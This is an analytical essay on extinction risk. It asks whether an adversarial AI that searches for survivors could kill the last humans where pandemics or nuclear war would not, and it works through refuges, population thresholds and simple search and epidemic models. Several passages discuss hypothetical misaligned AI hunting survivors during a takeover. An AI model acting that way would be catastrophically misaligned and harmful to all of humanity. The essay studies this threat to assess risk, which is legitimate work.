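# Can a threat reach the last human survivors? Adaptive pursuit compared with fire-and-forget weapons

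## What is the argument about human survivors, and who would the survivors be?

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Researchers who study it focus mostly on threats that people create, especially nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence that acts against the people who built it. Many of them rank AI highest. One reason is that a pandemic or a nuclear war would probably leave someone alive somewhere when it ended, whereas an intelligent adversary could look for the survivors.

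The argument rests on a contrast between two kinds of threat. A *fire-and-forget weapon* is one whose effects nobody redirects after its release in response to who is still alive. A *pursuer* is an agent that looks for survivors, learns from its failures and changes its methods or targets. These abilities may not matter equally. The most important might be searching, or it might be the capacity to keep trying for years. A hazard that lingers in the environment without maintenance might also kill the last survivors without looking for anyone. Judging these possibilities requires knowing who the survivors would be and how few of them could carry on.

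### Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe

Extinction is different from civilizational collapse. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), counts a civilization as collapsed when nearly all of the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications, effective government) are down at the same time for more than six months. Such a collapse would kill a vast number of people but could leave hundreds of millions alive. *Existential catastrophe* is a broader term for any permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, such as extinction or a worldwide tyranny from which nobody could ever recover.

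An AI takeover and the death of everyone are separate events, and the argument about survivors concerns only the second. In a reply to Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, the philosopher William MacAskill put the chance that humanity would survive past 2100 after an AI takeover at more than 50%, and perhaps at 80% or higher. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, thought there were compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result of such a takeover.

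*Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) describes a direct and an indirect route to extinction. On the direct route, roughly 99.99% of people die in the catastrophe and the rest die fairly soon afterwards. On the indirect route, the survivors live on for centuries or millennia without regaining modern technology, until an asteroid or a supervolcano kills them. A pursuer could make a difference only on the direct route.

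### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Humanity dies out only if a threat kills nearly everyone, leaving at most a remnant too small or too scattered to sustain itself.
2. Some people are always out of reach of a weapon released once, and there are enough of them to start again.
3. An intelligent adversary could find those people and go after them.
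4. So, of two attacks that kill the same share of humanity at the start, the one with an AI behind it is likelier to end in extinction.

Murphy (2021) made an unusually explicit version of the argument in *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Murphy urged readers who already accepted longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously, to worry less about engineered pandemics. Murphy allowed that such a pandemic might kill billions and bring down civilization, but argued that it would almost certainly spare a few hundred or a few thousand people in bunkers, on submarines ("sardines" is sailors' slang for submariners) and among isolated peoples, and that their descendants could probably rebuild over many generations. Murphy thought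 AI was different, writing, "A superintelligent malevolent AI could probably hunt everyone down."

Murphy wrote as a self-described non-expert in biotechnology, and the post is more useful for its clarity than as evidence. Alongside AI, Murphy listed two other events that would probably leave no survivors in the long run: runaway self-copying nanomachines, and a nuclear war so extreme that it contaminated all the land on the planet. Neither involves searching for survivors. The nanomachines would be everywhere and the contamination would outlast the shelters, so even on Murphy's account, pursuit is only one way to reach the last survivors.

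A commenter who works on biosecurity agreed that the point makes AI substantially more important than biology for longtermists. But a biomedical engineering student, posting as AllAmericanBreakfast, raised a second difficulty: a pandemic on this scale would almost certainly be a deliberate attack, and people able to carry it out might also prepare their own bunkers and plan in advance to track down the survivors and "finish the job". Premise 3 is true of any capable and determined adversary, human or artificial. A conclusion about AI in particular therefore needs a further premise, that an AI is more likely than a human group to want every last person dead, or better able to kill them all.

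A third commenter asked how likely each catastrophe was. The argument doesn't cover this, because it only compares how likely each kind of attack is to leave no survivors if it happens. Murphy conceded the point but replied that, for a longtermist, the difference in likelihood would have to be very large to change the ranking.

Recent writing still makes this argument. Hutchinson, writing in May 2026, reports that many longtermists consider misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) by far the most likely cause of extinction. They think humanity is fairly resilient even to shocks that kill the vast majority of people, "whereas a misaligned AI for whom humans were in the way" might cause extinction more intentionally. In AI 2027, a widely read scenario of an AI takeover, the AI hunts down the handful of survivors, who are preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines (quoted in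 *My response to AI 2027*, 2025). Snyder-Beattie, who works in biosecurity, explains in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* (2026) that over the years he has come to think biological threats, even exotic ones, are unlikely to cause human extinction directly. On this view, most existential risk from biology probably comes indirectly, for example from an AI using biological weapons as part of a takeover. This supports premise 2, and it comes from someone with strong professional reasons to take the danger seriously, though Snyder-Beattie does not rule out direct extinction.

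### Who would be out of reach

A *refuge* here means any place or way of life that cuts people off from a threat, whether or not it was meant to. Most existing refuges came about by accident.

Submarine crews are a common example of possible survivors. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, counted 59 nuclear submarines in the United States Navy in 2014, the largest such fleet in the world. Each had a crew of more than a hundred and could stay under water for over 90 days. If every submarine had been at sea at once, they would have carried about six thousand people or slightly more, but a navy never has its whole fleet at sea. The crews were also nearly all men, and the US Navy did not expect its first women on attack submarines until 2015. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), are more hopeful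 about what such vessels could become. They propose using military submarines, or craft derived from them, as purpose-made refuges that could supply energy, oxygen, fresh water and perhaps food for years.

Polar stations and remote islands would rely on distance for protection. Roughly a thousand people spend the southern winter at research stations in Antarctica, when few ships or aircraft can reach them, but they eat imported food and could not grow enough to replace it. A small island settlement such as Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, has only a couple of hundred inhabitants, though they fish and farm. Large islands could hold far more survivors. In her essay, Rodriguez names New Zealand and Australia as places where farming would probably still be possible in a nuclear winter. In the conversation with her, Wiblin suggests that a catastrophe might largely spare Tasmania and the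 Pacific islands, and she adds that Chile, with its coast for fishing, looks good in a couple of scenarios. Wiblin also says that if even 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, lives somewhere largely unaffected, it is more or less settled that not everybody dies.

Peoples who avoid contact with outsiders are another group of possible survivors. Beckstead, drawing on the advocacy group Survival International, put their number at over a hundred. A much fuller count, Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), found at least 196 peoples or groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. These communities have rights and plans of their own, and nobody should think of them as a reserve for everyone else. But they would have an advantage over any submarine crew in surviving a catastrophe elsewhere, because they already live without electricity, shops or imported food.

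The 196 uncontacted groups are less safe than their number suggests. Some are parts of a single larger people, and 95% live in the Amazon, so a disaster confined to one region could affect nearly all of them. Isolation protects them only while it lasts. According to Survival International, disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. The organisation warns that logging, mining, crime and other pressures could wipe out almost half of the groups within ten years. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on peoples in isolation, told Mongabay, in *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025), that he lacked the information to endorse the ten-year figure, though he agreed that the situation had reached a tipping point. Ranching and gold mining may end the groups' isolation within a decade,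 even in peacetime and with nobody intending extinction, so that isolation is weak support for the word "always" in premise 2.

Of the possible groups of survivors, people in shelters would be the largest if every place were filled. According to accounts Beckstead collected, Switzerland had places for its whole population of 7.6 million and about a million more, and stocked its communal bunkers with food for four and a half months. At least nine countries kept bunkers for their governments. One American firm had built 1,100 private shelters by 2010 and estimated that 10,000 people had access to them; its designs could support occupants for between six months and five years. Another firm had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by late 2012. These figures are more than a decade old, and a shelter saves only the people inside it when the danger arrives. Beckstead doubts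 that officials would have time to reach their bunkers after a warning of incoming missiles. Builders also did not always plan for repopulation; the American government's bunker at Mount Weather, for example, was at first all-male.

Most of these refuges are temporary. A submarine surfaces after a few months, an Antarctic station relies on the summer supply ship, and a typical shelter has no more than about a year of food. Uncontacted peoples and farming islanders are exceptions, since they can go on living as they do now. Everyone else has to leave eventually, and whether they have stayed long enough depends on what is outside when they do.

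### Why more bunkers would add little

Beckstead was unconvinced by the proposal to build more refuges to keep a catastrophe from causing extinction. A purpose-built refuge makes a difference only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilization recover in ways that survivors elsewhere could not. Most of the catastrophes in the literature fail at least one of these conditions.

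Some catastrophes, such as earthquakes and hurricanes, leave so many people and so much equipment untouched that a bunker is irrelevant. Others damage the environment permanently or for a very long time, so a refuge only postpones the problem. Pandemics fall in between, but accidental refuges, such as submarines and the hundred or more isolated peoples, already provide much of the protection a special shelter would. Beckstead therefore thought it would be extremely challenging for any pandemic, natural or engineered, to kill everyone except the occupants of such a shelter. He saw some appeal in special refuges only for famines and social breakdowns, where a secluded, well-supplied group might hold together while scattered survivors failed to coordinate.

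Beckstead classes runaway AI as "overkill", along with alien invasion. Refuges would be of limited use in these scenarios because such powerful hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". That claim is premise 3, and the paper doesn't argue for it. This hardly matters for a paper about the value of bunkers, but anyone who cites it as authority for what an AI could do to scattered people is relying on an assumption.

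In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2015), Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra are more optimistic about new refuges. They examine shelters that could run without any help from the surface, find ways around the problems of producing food and removing waste heat, and judge such refuges very promising. They disagree with Beckstead less than it seems, because they mainly ask whether a self-sufficient refuge could work, while Beckstead asks how much one more would add to existing refuges. Beckstead answers "not much" because many people would already be sheltered from a fire-and-forget weapon without having planned it, which supports premise 2.

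### How few people are enough

Premise 2 also requires enough survivors to begin again. Biologists call the smallest group likely to sustain itself over generations the *minimum viable population*. Rodriguez estimates that for humans this is between 100 and 1,000 people, provided there are enough of both sexes, and the working figure in the interview with Wiblin is a single group of about 300. Beckstead quotes an earlier paper in which Jason Matheny says that the populations of the Americas and Polynesia each began with fewer than 100 founders.

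Eight hundred people are 0.00001% of humanity, so a threat could kill 99.9999% of people and still leave ten times that many. The population could also recover from such a small group in a short time by historical standards. Rodriguez estimates that a population growing as fast as pre-industrial farmers did would increase tenfold in about 240 years. At that rate, 300 people would become eight billion in roughly 1,800 years.

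The minimum is a statement about risk and works poorly as a cliff edge. Inbreeding in a very small population makes inherited disease more common, which raises the chance of dying out without making it certain. Rodriguez's example is the world's ten million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people living some 600 to 800 years ago; they suffer higher rates of several genetic diseases, and their numbers grew rapidly all the same. One should treat such examples with some caution. The founding groups that geneticists can study are the ones that succeeded, and the bands of a hundred that landed somewhere and vanished left no descendants to sample. There is also a practical difference between 300 people in one valley and 300 people in thirty bands of ten who do not know of each other. (Forecasting tournaments sidestep the biology and simply set a cut-off of a few thousand survivors.)

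### What the survivors would live on

Rodriguez's essay is the fullest attempt to work out what would happen to the survivors after the first disaster. She judges extinction within about a generation to be exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity dies and the infrastructure is intact, very unlikely if 90% die amid wrecked infrastructure and a severe change in climate, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% die under similar conditions, leaving 800,000 people.

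Much of her confidence rests on the "grace period", a term she takes from the science writer Lewis Dartnell. The dead leave behind food, fuel, tools, medicines and libraries, and the fewer people survive, the longer these last. She estimates that the stocks would feed billions of people for several months to a year, and could in principle feed 800,000 people for fifty years or more, at which point spoilage becomes the limit. She says these estimates are rough. In the interview a year later, she gave a much shorter period for the first case, saying that half of humanity would use up the food in shops and granaries in days or weeks. The discrepancy hardly matters for extinction, because by the time the danger is real, so few people are left that the supply per person is enormous.

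It is unclear whether people who have never grown food could learn to do so in time, and the record of stranded explorers is discouraging. The Franklin expedition's more than one hundred fit, well-equipped men died slowly in an Arctic where Inuit families were living well, because the men did not know how to hunt there. Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and that the relevant knowledge is now in print. She searched a popular survival handbook for the facts that would have saved the explorers and found nearly all of them. The first reply is stronger, because reading about how to hunt seals does not make someone able to do it.

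She is open about the limits of her work and lists the hours she spent on each part. For the 99.99% case, the one closest to extinction, most parts took about an hour each. She asked the right questions and worked carefully, but her estimates are too rough for their exact values to be relied on much.

### Why scattered groups are hard to lose

The strongest part of the case for survival is arithmetic. If the survivors live in *n* separate groups, and each group dies out with probability *p* independently of the others, then the probability that all of them die out is *pⁿ*.

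If the 800,000 survivors are split into 800 groups of a thousand, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people are split into 80 groups of ten thousand, with the same 99% risk for each group, the chance is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. The results differ so much because the expected number of surviving groups is eight in the first case and 0.8 in the second. When each group's chance of survival is small, the probability that every group dies is close to *e*⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the expected number of surviving groups.

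| Number of groups | Chance that each dies out | Expected surviving groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 99% | 8 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 8 | 99% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 80 | 90% | 8 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 | 80% | 1.6 | 17% |

Rodriguez does not believe the 99% figure. She puts the risk at no more than 90% for a group of ten thousand and 80% for a group of a hundred thousand. The last two rows of the table use these estimates.

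The argument depends on the groups' fates being independent, as she points out several times. Her reasons for assuming this are sensible. Survivors would spread out to find food, and travel would be difficult, so a drought, flood or local epidemic would strike some groups and miss the rest. A disaster that ruins farming on one continent may also leave another tolerable. She also lists reasons to doubt independence, including a climate shock that everyone would feel, regional disasters, and the shared distrust of people who had lived through the same horror. The more the groups' fates are tied together, the more her calculations understate the danger.

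Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a common cause kills every group at once, and that otherwise the groups live or die separately as before. The probability of extinction with 800 groups is then just over 5%, more than 150 times the figure in the first row of the table. Dividing the survivors into 8,000 groups, or 80,000, would not bring it below 5%, because adding groups or spreading them out protects only against dangers that strike each group separately.

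Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, after 99.999% to 99.9999% of humanity has died. This is before allowing for damaged infrastructure or a changed climate, either of which would make survival harder. The threshold is far above the minimum viable population because, below it, bad harvests and ordinary disasters might be enough to kill the remaining groups. Premise 1 therefore needs careful reading, since a weapon does not have to kill the last few thousand people itself if the conditions it leaves behind will probably kill them.

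Among the best-known refuges, submarines at sea, Antarctic winter stations and the smallest islands hold several thousand people in all, and nobody knows exactly how many uncontacted people there are. If only these groups survived, humanity might well be at or below the number at which Rodriguez expects it to die out. Uncontacted peoples would have better odds than she gives, since she worries about people who must learn to feed themselves. But the better reason to expect survivors after a pandemic or a nuclear war is that such disasters are uneven, and would spare far more ordinary people in remote places than any bunker could hold.

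Rodriguez deliberately left out a pursuer, meaning an agent that tries to target each group of survivors, because she was asking whether a collapse would lead to extinction without a second catastrophe. She doubts that weapons of mass destruction could kill off the remaining survivors, partly because they would live in "small bands that can't each be individually targeted". Threats that people carry to one another, which some writers call vector risks, stop where human contact stops. An agency risk, which is a threat that deliberately seeks people out, may still reach people beyond that point.

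Such an agent would be the kind of common cause that sets a minimum probability of extinction. The same adversary, with the same knowledge, would threaten every group, and it could apply what it learned from failing against one group to the next. Even if it only partly linked the groups' fates, the risk could rise sharply. If it cut each group's chance of escape from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the chance that the 800 groups would leave no survivors would rise from nearly zero to 45%, about the same as for 80 groups at the original odds.

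A threat that hunts survivors could also do damage without finding anyone. In Rodriguez's third case, the survivors might start out in bands of ten, well below a viable size, and her optimism depends on these bands meeting and merging within a generation. One of her two main worries is that they might avoid each other out of fear. She thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all do this for a whole generation, because the fear of infection or robbery would fade and the advantages of company would outweigh it. But people who believed something was still hunting them would have a much better reason to stay apart.

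## What lets a threat reach everyone?

A threat can reach scattered people without hunting them. It might already be wherever they go, travel with them, or ruin the land they live on. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, sorted these possibilities into classes in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They wanted to know which policies would stop which kinds of catastrophe, but their classes also help show what the argument about survivors assumes.

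### Five routes to extinction

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence against a catastrophe: preventing it from starting, responding before it becomes global, and, if both fail, having enough survivors to recover. They call the last layer resilience. A threat can defeat it directly, by killing everyone, or indirectly, by leaving survivors who cannot last.

A *ubiquity risk* reaches everyone by being everywhere that people are or could plausibly be. Examples are a burst of gamma rays from space that strikes the whole planet, and a deadly poison spread through the atmosphere in sufficient quantity. A *vector risk* reaches only the places where people are, because people carry it there. Pandemics are vector risks, and harmful ideas that pass from person to person and devices that people take everywhere may be too. To cause extinction by itself, a vector would also have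 to get into shelters, submarines and the territories of isolated peoples.

A threat that is neither everywhere nor carried by people could reach everyone only by chance or by design. The paper says that we would have to be "extraordinarily unlucky" for chance to do it, and sets that possibility aside. This leaves *agency risk*, in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody. The agent could be a human group, a machine (the paper gives the example of an AI that kills people to stop them interfering with it) or even an alien. It need not be malicious, since it could set out to reach every person on Earth for some other reason and kill them by accident.

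The paper gives no calculation for its claim about chance, but the arithmetic of scattered groups supports the claim for a single attack, provided that the groups' fates are independent. The paper does not discuss a threat that gets many chances, which might succeed by luck even if it could not succeed in one attack.

The indirect routes leave people alive for a time. A *habitat risk* damages the environment until it cannot easily support human life. An asteroid might throw up enough dust to stop farming for many years, or an environmental change might leave people with too few healthy children to replace themselves. A *capability risk* takes away something a society needs in the long run. Civilization might collapse, never fully recover, and then, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years later, be destroyed by a disaster that a more advanced society would have survived.

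These classes describe routes, so one kind of weapon can appear in several of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat a nuclear war that leads to a nuclear winter as a habitat risk, and one that leads to an irreversible collapse as a capability risk. If the makers of a pandemic then tracked down the survivors, the threat would begin as a vector risk and end as an agency risk. The boundary between direct and indirect risks is also not always clear. A threat that kills 99.9999% of people is strictly an indirect risk, because it causes extinction only if the survivors fail to recover. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out in a note that anything so deadly must have had some way of reaching almost everyone. It would leave about 8,000 people, which is near the level at which Rodriguez expects extinction to follow anyway.

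### The chance that a catastrophe becomes extinction

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability *p* that a particular threat causes extinction within a given period, say by 2100, as a product:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Both *g* and *e* are conditional, so *e* applies only to cases in which prevention and response have already failed.

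The argument about survivors concerns only *e*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one threat has a 2% chance of becoming a global catastrophe (*c* × *g*) and an *e* of 1 in 1,000. Another has only a 0.2% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, but its *e* is 50%. The second threat is then fifty times as likely to cause extinction. People who disagree about which threat is greater may therefore differ only about what happens to the last survivors, or they may agree about that and differ about *c*, as Murphy's critics partly did.

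A high value of *e* needs its own explanation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of the ways AI could lead to disaster, argues that because people live far apart and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, a process capable of wrecking the world's institutions would still need an "additional mechanism" to kill every survivor. Evidence that *c* and *g* are high does not show that such a mechanism exists. This needs qualifying, at least for a deliberate adversary, because *e* covers only the cases in which the adversary has already beaten prevention and response. Those adversaries are mostly the more capable ones, which are also more likely to kill the remaining survivors.

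The formula treats each threat separately, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out interactions. For instance, travel restrictions during a pandemic might strengthen the response but weaken resilience by slowing the research that would have produced a treatment. Two global catastrophes in quick succession might also cause extinction when neither would have alone. The value of *e* thus depends on the survivors' condition as well as on the weapon.

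### Feedback, endurance and persistence

Agency risk is still too broad a class to settle which property matters. An adversary might strike once, after perfect preparation, or carry on for centuries without learning anything. Three properties need separating, because each can occur without the other two. *Feedback* is information about who has survived, which an agent uses to choose its next action. *Endurance* is how long an agent can keep operating and trying. *Persistence* is how long a hazard stays dangerous in the environment without maintenance.

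*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a short wartime paper that helped bring feedback into the study of machines, defined it as control by the margin of error between an object's present state and its goal, with signals from the goal correcting the action while it is under way. Its example of a machine with a purpose of its own is a target-seeking torpedo, which has feedback but almost no endurance, since its run lasts only minutes. Many "fire-and-forget" missiles, which can steer themselves after launch, also have this kind of feedback. The argument about survivors depends on feedback between attacks, when somebody finds out who is still alive and acts on that information.

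Good information before an attack is different from feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a snake that strikes at a frog too quickly for the snake's eyes to correct the movement, so the strike has a target but no feedback. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues combine preparation and feedback when they write that an agent has the advantage of "anticipation of and response to possible survival plans". Anticipation requires knowledge before the attack, while response requires knowledge after it. A group of people might plan well but be unable to follow up, particularly if the attack also destroyed the group's own communications.

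A system can respond to feedback without learning. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a thermostat responds to room temperature through a rule that may never change. A pursuer does more than apply a fixed rule.

Clocks have endurance without feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe them as orderly but without any final state to reach. (Sienicki and Sienicki call roughly the same property "persistence". They warn that a long-running process may be tightly constrained, while one brief action can have lasting effects.) A more instructive example is mass drug administration, in which health workers offer a medicine to everyone in an area and repeat this, often every year. If they do not use the record of one round to change the next, the programme continues without feedback and may keep missing the same people.

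Dyson, Stolk and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and modelling the effects of systematic non-adherence to mass drug administration*, found correlations between treatment rounds of 0.281 to 0.535 in published data. A correlation of zero would mean that each round missed people at random, and one would mean that every round missed the same people. *Modelling trachoma post-2020* simulated the effect of this correlation on treatment for trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness. The target was to bring a sign of active disease below 5% among children aged one to nine by 2030. In one setting, under the more effective of two accelerated treatment plans, 90.3% of simulations met the target when the rounds missed people at random, compared with 67.9% at a correlation of 0.3 and 38.9% at 0.5. The comparison with weapons is loose, because people whom the rounds miss can reinfect those who were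 treated. But the programmes do try to reach everyone, and repeated rounds achieve much less than their number would suggest. In an attack, the equivalent would be *correlated survival*, the tendency of the same people or groups to escape every time.

Landmines have only persistence. A mine doesn't search for people or make repeated attempts, but it can kill someone long after the army that laid it has left. Unexploded bombs and shells can do the same, though nobody planned it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. New use of mines contributed to that figure, so it doesn't measure persistence alone. Mines harm people who walk onto them, so a minefield that nobody needs to cross endangers no one.

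### A model of hidden groups

A small model can compare these properties. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let a group's *contact rate*, *r*, be the chance per unit of time that the threat reaches it, and suppose that contact is always fatal. If the rate stays constant, the probability that the group escapes for *T* years is

*e*^(−*rT*)

(The *e* in this expression is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the *e* in *c* × *g* × *e*.) At a contact rate of 1 per year, a group has a 37% chance of lasting one year and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten. At a rate of 0.01, the chance of contact is roughly 1% each year.

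The expression has long been used in the theory of search, which began with the US Navy's efforts to find hostile submarines in the Second World War (*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, 2026). Rescue services now use the same mathematics to find people lost at sea. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives it for a searcher who travels a random path of length *L* across an area *A* and detects anything within a strip of width *W*. If the path is cut into *n* equal pieces, each covers a fraction *WL*/*nA* of the area, so the chance of missing a motionless object on all of them is (1 − *WL*/*nA*)ⁿ, which approaches *e*^(−*WL*/*A*) as *n* grows. At a steady speed, the length of the path is proportional to the time spent, which gives *e*^(−*rT*).

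In a hypothetical population of 1,000 groups of survivors, 990 have a contact rate of 1 per year, and the other ten, which are much better hidden, have a rate of 0.01. After ten years, the expected number of surviving groups is 0.04 among the 990 and 9.05 among the ten, so nearly all the groups that remain are the better-hidden ones.

The average contact rate would have hidden this. The mean across the thousand groups is 0.99 per year, and if every group had that rate, only 0.05 groups would be left on average after ten years, and extinction would be about 95% likely. In the mixed population, the chance that all thousand groups have gone by then is less than one in ten billion. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* explains that when some individuals are frailer than others, a population's death rate climbs more slowly than any individual's risk, because the frail die first. The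 same effect occurs here, but each group's risk is constant, so the average rate among the surviving groups falls, from 0.99 to about 0.015 in ten years. An observer might wrongly conclude that the threat was weakening or the survivors were learning.

The table shows how long it would take to cut the expected number of hard groups from ten to 0.05, when there is about a 5% chance that any remain.

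| What the threat does | Contact rate of the hard groups, per year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 0.01 | 530 years |
| Reaches the easy groups ten times as fast | 0.01 | 530 years |
| Doubles its rate against the hard groups | 0.02 | 265 years |
| Raises that rate tenfold | 0.1 | 53 years |
| Raises it to the rate for the easy groups | 1 | 5.3 years |
| Cannot reach the hard groups | 0 | never |

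With every group at a rate of 1, the 990 easy groups take longer to reach than the others because there are so many of them. About five would still be left after 5.3 years, and the expected total number of groups left would not fall to 0.05 until nearly the end of the tenth year, which is still far short of five centuries.

The contact rate of the best-hidden groups therefore matters most. Greater power against everyone else makes almost no difference to whether anybody survives. More time can in principle substitute for a higher rate, since only the product *rT* matters for any one group, and multiplying the time by a hundred has the same effect as multiplying the rate by a hundred. But the time required may be absurdly long. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define extinction risk over a fixed period, and a threat that had 75 years at the old rate would have about a 1 in 600 chance of reaching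 all ten hard groups. At a rate of 1, it would be almost certain to reach them all in that time.

Feedback can raise the rate where it is lowest, because each failure shows where the effort fell short. Preparation might also raise it, as might a hazard that was still present when people had to leave their shelters. An orderly search also does better than a random one. The Coast Guard's upper limit is an ideal sensor that sweeps the area in perfectly parallel strips and misses nothing in its path, so it finds every motionless object in a single pass. With the effort behind a rate of 0.01, that pass would take a hundred years, far less than 530. Such a search would reach everyone without feedback, but only if detection were perfect and survivors stayed exactly where they were for the whole century.

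If the contact rate is zero, the chance of escape is 1 however long the threat lasts. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* contains a proof that, for stationary targets, the chance of detection under a certain kind of optimal plan approaches one as search time goes to infinity. This result doesn't establish how long detection would take, or that a threat with no way of making contact would ever succeed. A rate of zero is also hard to distinguish from a low one. At a rate of 0.01 per year for each of the ten hard groups, there is a 37% chance that none would be lost in the first decade, so ten years without a loss would be poor evidence of permanent safety.

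### Growth, hiding and counterattack

The survivors in this model never have children, move or fight back. Each omission makes slow threats look more dangerous than they would be.

Population growth matters most over long periods, because a slow threat has to outpace births. At the pre-industrial rate that Rodriguez uses, a population grows by just under 1% a year. If the number of hidden groups grows at that rate, and new groups are as well hidden as the old ones, growth almost cancels a contact rate of 0.01 per year. After 530 years, the expected number of hard groups is about eight instead of 0.05, and the chance that all of them are gone is about 21% instead of 95%. At a contact rate of 1 per year, the same growth delays the result by less than a month.

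Survivors may also learn to be harder to find. Suppose that the hard groups halve their contact rate every ten years, starting from 0.01 a year. Even if the threat continues forever, their total exposure will never exceed 0.144, so each group has an 87% chance of never being reached. A group can therefore escape a permanent threat without its contact rate ever reaching zero, if the rate falls fast enough. Movement can also disrupt a search. The Coast Guard warns that search patterns designed for motionless objects can go badly wrong when the object is drifting, because the area searched differs from the area planned. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought continuous feedback was most useful when the goal moves. The survivors' ability to learn is therefore a reason to think that feedback matters more than the model suggests, but also a reason to doubt that a pursuer could keep its contact rate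 steady, let alone raise it.

Finally, the threat may not last. People might attack it, or it might break down or run out of supplies. Suppose it has a 10% risk per year of stopping for good, so it lasts ten years on average. At a contact rate of 1, it has a 75% chance of reaching all ten hard groups before it stops. At a rate of 0.01, the chance is about 1 in 185,000.

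## Why do a single pandemic and a nuclear war tend to leave survivors?

A pandemic or a nuclear war can end without anyone stopping it, because a pandemic runs short of people to infect and a nuclear war runs short of warheads. Whether anyone survives depends on how far the infection or destruction spreads before then. For pandemics, a short equation gives a first estimate of that spread.

### How an epidemic ends

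Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If *R* is 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then twenty-seven. Growth slows as more of the people each case meets have already had the disease. *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme, 2025) surveys the theory, which goes back to a 1927 paper. When a share *s* of the population is still uninfected, each case infects *sR* others on average. Once *s* falls below 1/*R*, each case infects fewer than one other on average. If *R* is 3, this point comes when a third of the population has still not caught the disease.

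Many of that third will catch it anyway, because a large number of people are infectious at the turning point. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives the final total in a few lines. Suppose that a share *z* of a large population eventually catches the disease. Each of them transmits it *R* times on average, counting transmissions to people who have already had it, so the average person receives *Rz* transmissions. If these fall at random, the chance of receiving none is *e*^(−*Rz*). This is also the share of people who escape, 1 − *z*, which gives the final-size equation:

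*z* = 1 − *e*^(−*Rz*)

The equation can be solved by repeated substitution. With an *R* of 3, putting *z* = 1 into the right-hand side gives 0.950, putting that back in gives 0.942, and the answer settles at about 0.94, so roughly 6% of people escape infection.

| *R* | Share who escape infection | Out of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 480 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 56 million |
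| 10 | 0.0045% | 360,000 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 2,400 |

An *R* of 10 is very high, though estimates for a few familiar childhood diseases are higher. At that level, 360,000 people escape, well above the number at which Rodriguez expects extinction. They would be scattered, with about 45 in a city of a million. The 2,400 in the last row are below her threshold, so the equation alone does not guarantee that humanity survives.

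But the table assumes that the whole world mixes like a single crowd and that nobody takes precautions, both of which make the disease spread further. Its last column is a count of survivors only if every infection is fatal. If the disease killed 99% of the people it infected, about 80 million would survive even if everyone on Earth caught it.

The equation's third assumption, which favours the survivors, is that people who have had the disease either remain in the crowd and absorb transmissions harmlessly, or die and leave everyone else with fewer contacts. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024) explain in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* that when transmission depends on how densely hosts live, a pathogen dies out before its host does. Transmission of some sexually transmitted or insect-borne infections does not depend on density, so there is no threshold density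 below which the pathogen dies out. In a simple model of a disease that kills everyone it infects, nobody survives if the living replace every lost contact by meeting one another more often. Neighbours in one town might replace contacts this way for a while, but people on different continents could not.

### Unequal exposure and changed behaviour

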